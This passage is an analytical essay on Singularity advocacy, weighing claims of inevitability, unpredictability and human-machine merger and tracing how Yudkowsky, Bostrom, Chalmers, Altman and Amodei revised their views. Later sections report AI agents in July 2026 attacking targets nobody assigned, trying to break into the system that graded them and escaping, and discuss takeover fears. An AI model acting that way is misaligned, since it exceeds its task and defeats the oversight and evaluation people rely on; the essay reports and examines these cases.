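Most campaigners do not aim to prevent superintelligence permanently. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, complained that people who fear destructive AI usually plan to build a safer version first and hardly consider not building it. She argued that slowing down at least deserved consideration. By 2026 it was being considered, mostly through plans for delay. Rodriguez and Cox introduce an interview about "Plan A", a proposal for the United States and China to negotiate a slowdown. Even under this plan, only 8 percent of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* supports serious efforts at restraint but accepts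 that the available options could do more harm than good, even while some danger remains. Superintelligence could still arrive if these campaigners got everything they wanted, and Vinge's conclusion would still hold.

Prevention is much harder because it has to succeed every year. If a ban has a probability h of failing each year, the chance that it survives n years is

(1 − h)^n

With a 1 percent risk of failure each year, a ban has a 37 percent chance of lasting a century and almost none of lasting a thousand years. The strongest argument for Vinge's claim that the Singularity will happen is that even a small constant risk makes failure almost certain eventually. But the risk may fall as a habit of restraint takes hold. If it starts at 1 percent a year and halves every decade, the ban has about an 82 percent chance of lasting for ever.

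For AI, the risk seems more likely to rise. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, so inspectors would have to watch more and more computers. They suggest that steering development may be more feasible than restricting it, for example by favouring kinds of AI that help defenders more than attackers.

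## Where the four claims conflict, and which ones later advocates keep

The advice to steer AI rather than restrict it makes sense only if people can foresee some of the results and still change them. The strong version of the unpredictability claim rules out foreseeing them, and the strong version of the inevitability claim seems to rule out changing them. The movement's own literature has the same difficulty, because nobody can consistently hold the strong versions of all four claims.

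### Promising a future that nobody can foresee

If nobody can know anything about life after the Singularity, then nobody can predict that machines will cure every disease. Nor can anyone predict that everyone will die. Bostrom's 1998 objection, that total ignorance leaves people no reason to prefer one policy to another, applies to both hopes and fears.

Advocates could limit the promise that technology solves problems to the years just before the Singularity. AI might cure most cancers while people still understood the world, and whatever came next could stay unknown. The two claims would then be consistent, but the cured patients might lose everything a year later, so the cures are a poor reason to welcome the Singularity itself.

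A conditional promise works better. People can predict that a superintelligence will cure a disease if a cure is physically possible and the machine's goals include helping patients recover, just as a beginner can predict that a chess champion will win. This fits the weak unpredictability claim, but it makes the promise depend on the machine's goals, and even people who could choose those goals might not agree on them. Fortune quotes Altman asking whose values AI should follow if different parts of humanity disagree.

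Chalmers also points out that an intelligence explosion directly increases only the abilities that help to build better machines, such as programming. Other abilities grow only if they are correlated with these, which he finds more plausible for scientific ability than for the ability to be happy. He suggests that the machines might still be good at designing happy minds. But new happy minds would not help unhappy people who are already alive.

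### Working for something that will happen anyway

The conflict between inevitability and activism dates back to ancient philosophy. According to the "idle argument", if you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, so calling one is pointless. The Stoic Chrysippus answered that you may be fated to recover by calling the doctor. Vinge's argument from competition has the same form as Chrysippus's answer, since he expects the Singularity because people will work for it.

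This answer shows that effort in general matters, but not that any one person's effort does. If one of a hundred competing laboratories closes, another will finish the work. An activist who accepts inevitability can still try to change when the Singularity comes or how well it turns out.

Yudkowsky's early activism was partly about timing. *The Plan to Singularity*, which he wrote before July 2000, set a target date of 2010 and explained why 2005 would be better. Hurrying makes sense if the Singularity is sure to be good, because about 60 million people die every year.

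If the outcome is uncertain, an earlier date may mean a worse result. Suppose that a good Singularity would save everyone alive at the time and a bad one would kill them all. Let p be the chance of a good one now, and suppose that a year's delay raises it by Δ. About 0.75 percent of the population would die during that year, so the delay saves more of today's people if

0.9925 × (p + Δ) > p

which is roughly Δ > 0.0076 × p. If p is 0.8, a year of safety work is worth its cost in lives when it raises the chance of success by more than about 0.6 percentage points. Counting future generations strengthens the case for delay enormously. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimated that a utilitarian should accept a delay of more than ten million years to reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point.

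Amodei summed up the best reconciliation in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025): "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." In November 2026, he added in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the industry also needs to slow down. On this view, the event is still inevitable, but people can choose when it happens and how well it goes.

### Merging with machines that do not wait

A gradual merger with machines takes time. In Chalmers's example of gradual replacement, a patient named Dave would need 100 months of surgery. At the pace METR measured, the length of the tasks that AI can complete would double 25 times in that period, growing about 33-million-fold. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, but Dave could not count on AI staying at the level he expected to match when he agreed to the surgery.

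The need to keep up with fast machines also affects what kind of merger could work. Chalmers thinks that people who want to match nonbiological systems will probably have to give up their biological core entirely, by gradual replacement or by uploading. On this view, someone who chose implants as a cautious middle way would have to go much further.

Kurzweil avoids the conflict by spacing out his dates. According to itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026), he stood by his 2029 forecast in September and expected merging with machines to multiply human intelligence up to a millionfold by 2045. His schedule leaves 16 years in which machines are as capable as people but have not yet far surpassed them. The kind of intelligence explosion Good described might take much less time.

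Governments and companies could instead slow AI development until implants or uploading caught up, but then people's safety would depend mostly on the slowdown.

The more promising way to reconcile the claims is for AI to come first and then develop the technology for merging, perhaps by solving problems in neuroscience that human researchers have not been able to. People would depend on the AI being safe before they merged with it, so merging could be a benefit of safe AI but not the means of making it safe.

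This is a problem for Musk and Altman. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) reports that they have described merging as the only hope of controlling superintelligent machines. In "The Gentle Singularity", Altman (2025) calls superintelligence close but mentions fast brain-computer interfaces only among the wonders that might arrive by about 2035. On that timetable, superintelligent machines would arrive before the interfaces needed to control them.

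### Three schools of thought

Yudkowsky (2007) found related conflicts when he sorted writers on the Singularity into three schools, each with a core claim and a bolder one he called its strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up | Progress follows smooth curves, so people can date future inventions | Kurzweil and others |
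| Event horizon | Smarter-than-human minds will make the future different in kind | Nobody can predict anything after they appear | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can make themselves smarter still | The feedback rapidly produces superintelligence | Good, Yudkowsky |

He calls the schools logically distinct, so a person can accept one core claim without the others. Technology could accelerate for centuries while humans remained the most intelligent beings on Earth. A machine smarter than people could make the world very strange even if it never built a better machine. Self-improvement could begin after a long period of slow progress. The core claims do support one another, since faster progress in computing makes smarter machines more likely, and smarter machines would speed up progress.

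The strong claims tend to contradict each other. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who extends Moore's law past the first smarter-than-human AI to make predictions about 2099. This forecast has no basis if nobody can outguess a superhuman mind, and it is much too slow if an intelligence explosion occurs, because the designers will then think at the speed of transistors instead of neurons. The strong explosion claim also conflicts with absolute unpredictability, since it predicts that superhuman minds will keep improving themselves until they approach physical limits.

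Kurzweil could answer that his curve already includes what intelligent machines will contribute. He would then need evidence about how fast machines improve machines, but his historical data come from computers that people designed.

Whether the explosion happens depends on how many further improvements each improvement triggers. Yudkowsky compares the process to a nuclear chain reaction, which grows only if each fission triggers more than one other on average. If each improvement triggers an average of 0.99 more, one improvement leads to about 100 in all before the process dies out. At an average of 1.01, the process continues until it meets some other limit.

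The core claims of the three schools don't guarantee a good outcome or require people to merge with machines, so someone can accept all three claims and still expect humanity to die out.

### What later advocates kept

Yudkowsky came to expect extinction if AI development continues. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, call for an international ban on building superintelligence. The table compares their position with those of other authors. Each cell draws on the text listed at the start of its row unless it cites another.

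| Text | Problem-solver | Merger | Unpredictability | Inevitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, *The Plan to Singularity* (2000) | Yes: superhuman intelligence is desirable, in *The Singularitarian Principles* | AI first, because enhancing people is harder | Strong: "Mu", in the 1998 debate | People can bring it forward |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) | No: with present methods, everyone dies | No: machines replace people | Weak: the end is clear, the path is not | No: governments can still stop it |
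| Bostrom, *Superintelligence* (2014) | Only if people learn to control it first | Implants will probably come too late | Weak: most goals give a machine reason to seek resources | A sizeable chance by mid-century |
| Chalmers, *The Singularity* (2010) | Possible, but so is extinction | Uploading could let people take part | Weak: tentative generalisations are possible | Only absent defeaters |
| Kurzweil, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) | Yes, including ageing | Central, by 2045 | Weak: he gives dates | Growth trends lead to it |
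| Altman, *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) | In theory, given good governance | Slow, and some people will decline | Weak: hard to imagine, manageable to live through | Already under way |
| Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) | Yes, if developers choose carefully | Uploading is possible but not soon, in *Machines of Loving Grace* | Weak: people can study the risks and reduce them | Stopping is infeasible, slowing is not |

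Only Yudkowsky's early position includes the strong unpredictability claim. The later authors all make definite claims about what superintelligence would bring, so they avoid the first conflict. Kurzweil has changed least, and he supports the merger through his work for Subsense as well as in his writing.

### From a promised good outcome to danger

Yudkowsky now thinks that the work he urged his followers to do in *The Singularitarian Principles* would kill everyone. He still thinks, as he did in 2000, that AI is easier to develop than enhanced human intelligence. He once saw this as a reason to build AI first, but it now alarms him because he considers AI deadly.

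His view of what intelligence brings with it has changed. In essays from 2008, he recalled assuming that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what was right and do it. He and Soares now argue as follows:

1. Developers train modern AI instead of designing it line by line, so they cannot choose its goals directly.
2. Training produces goals that only resemble the intended ones. Evolution favoured ancestors who liked energy-rich food, for example, and their descendants invented sweeteners with no energy in them.
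3. A superintelligence with such goals would use up the resources that people need to live.
4. People could not stop it.

This departure answers a real objection, because a promise about superintelligence means little until someone explains what the machine will want. But the new forecast needs the same explanation. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that some outcomes are easy to predict even when the details are not. For example, we can predict that an ice cube will melt in hot water without knowing where each molecule will go. The logic is sound, but we can predict the melting because physicists have tested the laws behind it many times, and we have no comparable observations of what a superintelligence wants.

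Their second step has some support from recent events. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the system that graded them. The third step is less certain, because a machine whose goals differed slightly from the intended ones might still leave room for people.

Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of this kind could take over the entire internet. He still believes that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years. He thinks the danger depends on how developers train and test their models, and that the right choices can make it very small, so he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He therefore disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares mainly about whether developers can learn to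 control the goals that training produces.

### From inevitability to choice

Chalmers argues that a Singularity will happen "absent defeaters," but he does not count a lack of ability as a defeater. His argument would therefore be wrong if each improvement were much smaller than the last, so that machines soon lacked the ability to go on. If he counted anything that would prevent a Singularity as a defeater, he would have shown only that it will happen unless something prevents it.

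Chalmers thinks decisions by people or machines are the most likely things to prevent the Singularity. He accepts that a single superhuman AI that wanted to build better ones would make the Singularity inevitable if it came first, but other AI systems might be able to control one that came later. When he raised the subject at the US military academy at West Point, cadets and staff agreed that the government would not try to prevent such machines, because a foreign power might then build them first. Chalmers concludes only that prevention might not succeed indefinitely.

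The qualification answers the charge of technological determinism because it allows human decisions to change the result. Hanson objected that it made the conclusion too weak to matter, because rising IQ scores and cultural development would eventually produce superintelligence anyway. Chalmers replied that IQ scores rise by about three points per decade. That is 90 points in 300 years, far less than the gap between a mouse and a human.

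Bostrom also replaced certainty with probability, but Fisher and Severini doubt that he abandoned the older assumptions. In *Superintelligence*, he set aside Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments and used surveys of experts to estimate when machines would reach human-level intelligence. Fisher and Severini suspect that Singularitarian ideas had already influenced those experts, so relying on the surveys hid those ideas and made them look scientific. Only 31 percent of those invited to the more recent survey responded, and about 68 percent of the respondents came from conferences that the survey's creators ran. People who expect human-level AI may also be more willing to respond.

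The survey's results allow a partial test. The median participant at conferences on human-level AI gave it a 50% chance of existing by 2040, while the median respondent in a group of highly cited AI researchers gave it the same chance by 2050. If the second group was less influenced by the movement, that influence made the estimate about ten years earlier. This would hardly affect Bostrom's cautious conclusion that there was "a fairly sizeable chance" by the middle of the century.

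In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and got a similar median estimate, 2047, for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. But the median estimate for when machines could fully automate every occupation was 2116. A 69-year gap between the answers to two closely related questions suggests that expert opinion is an unreliable basis for a date.

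A larger survey also cannot show where the experts got their expectations, so Fisher and Severini's suspicion remains reasonable. Their suspicion affects the urgency of Bostrom's warning more than its content, because his arguments about what a superintelligence would do don't depend on when it arrives.

Amodei moved towards choice because he now sees more use for a pause. In 2023 he saw little use for one because models could not act coherently or deceive people to any significant extent. He thought studying them to prepare for dangerous AI was like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He thinks current models are worth studying, so researchers could make good use of an extra year or two. But he still calls a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

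In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) goes further and says that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation shapes what companies find profitable. He also asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and notes that Amodei's company is winning the race. Amodei's proposals for legislation answer part of this criticism, but a company that helps write the rules may still do so in its own interest.

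### From a sudden break to a gradual one

Altman begins "The Gentle Singularity" with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He then describes a world in the 2030s where people still love their families and swim in lakes, though Vinge thought nobody could see past that point. He says exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards, but it's one smooth curve."

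This is accurate, but an exponential curve has no knee. It would have looked the same to someone in 1975, so its shape isn't evidence that a takeoff has started.

The gradual account answers the objection that Kurzweil's trends contain no sudden break, but not the worry about losing control, since people can lose control of something that changes smoothly. In *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, the economic commentator James Pethokoukis treats Altman's title as an attempt to persuade readers that the change will be manageable. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Mowshowitz complains that Altman tries to reassure people when the default outcome is clearly not fine.

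Altman predicted that 2026 would probably bring systems capable of novel insights, and AI's mathematical discoveries that year proved him right. He also says that developers must solve the alignment problem, which is how to make AI reliably act on what people collectively want, but he offers no method. Calling the singularity "gentle" therefore changes the tone of the claim more than the argument for it.

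A gradual Singularity is also harder to test. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, observes that on Altman's account each new ability could count as a sign that the Singularity has arrived. The founders of the payments company Stripe told investors that the world had entered the Singularity on 1 January 2026. Kahn reports that incorporations through one of Stripe's services had more than doubled and new sign-ups had risen by 50 percent. These figures are good evidence that AI makes it easier to start a business, but a rise in new companies is not the end of the human era that Vinge predicted.

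Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech, applied a stricter test after OpenAI's agents escaped in July. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the Singularity would require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself. The agents had been pursuing a task people gave them, and OpenAI could still shut them down.

Altman's essay also suggests that AI might do a decade's worth of research in a year, or even in a month. At the faster rate, a single year would bring 120 years' worth of research. That is hard to call gentle, even though the curve could still be smooth.
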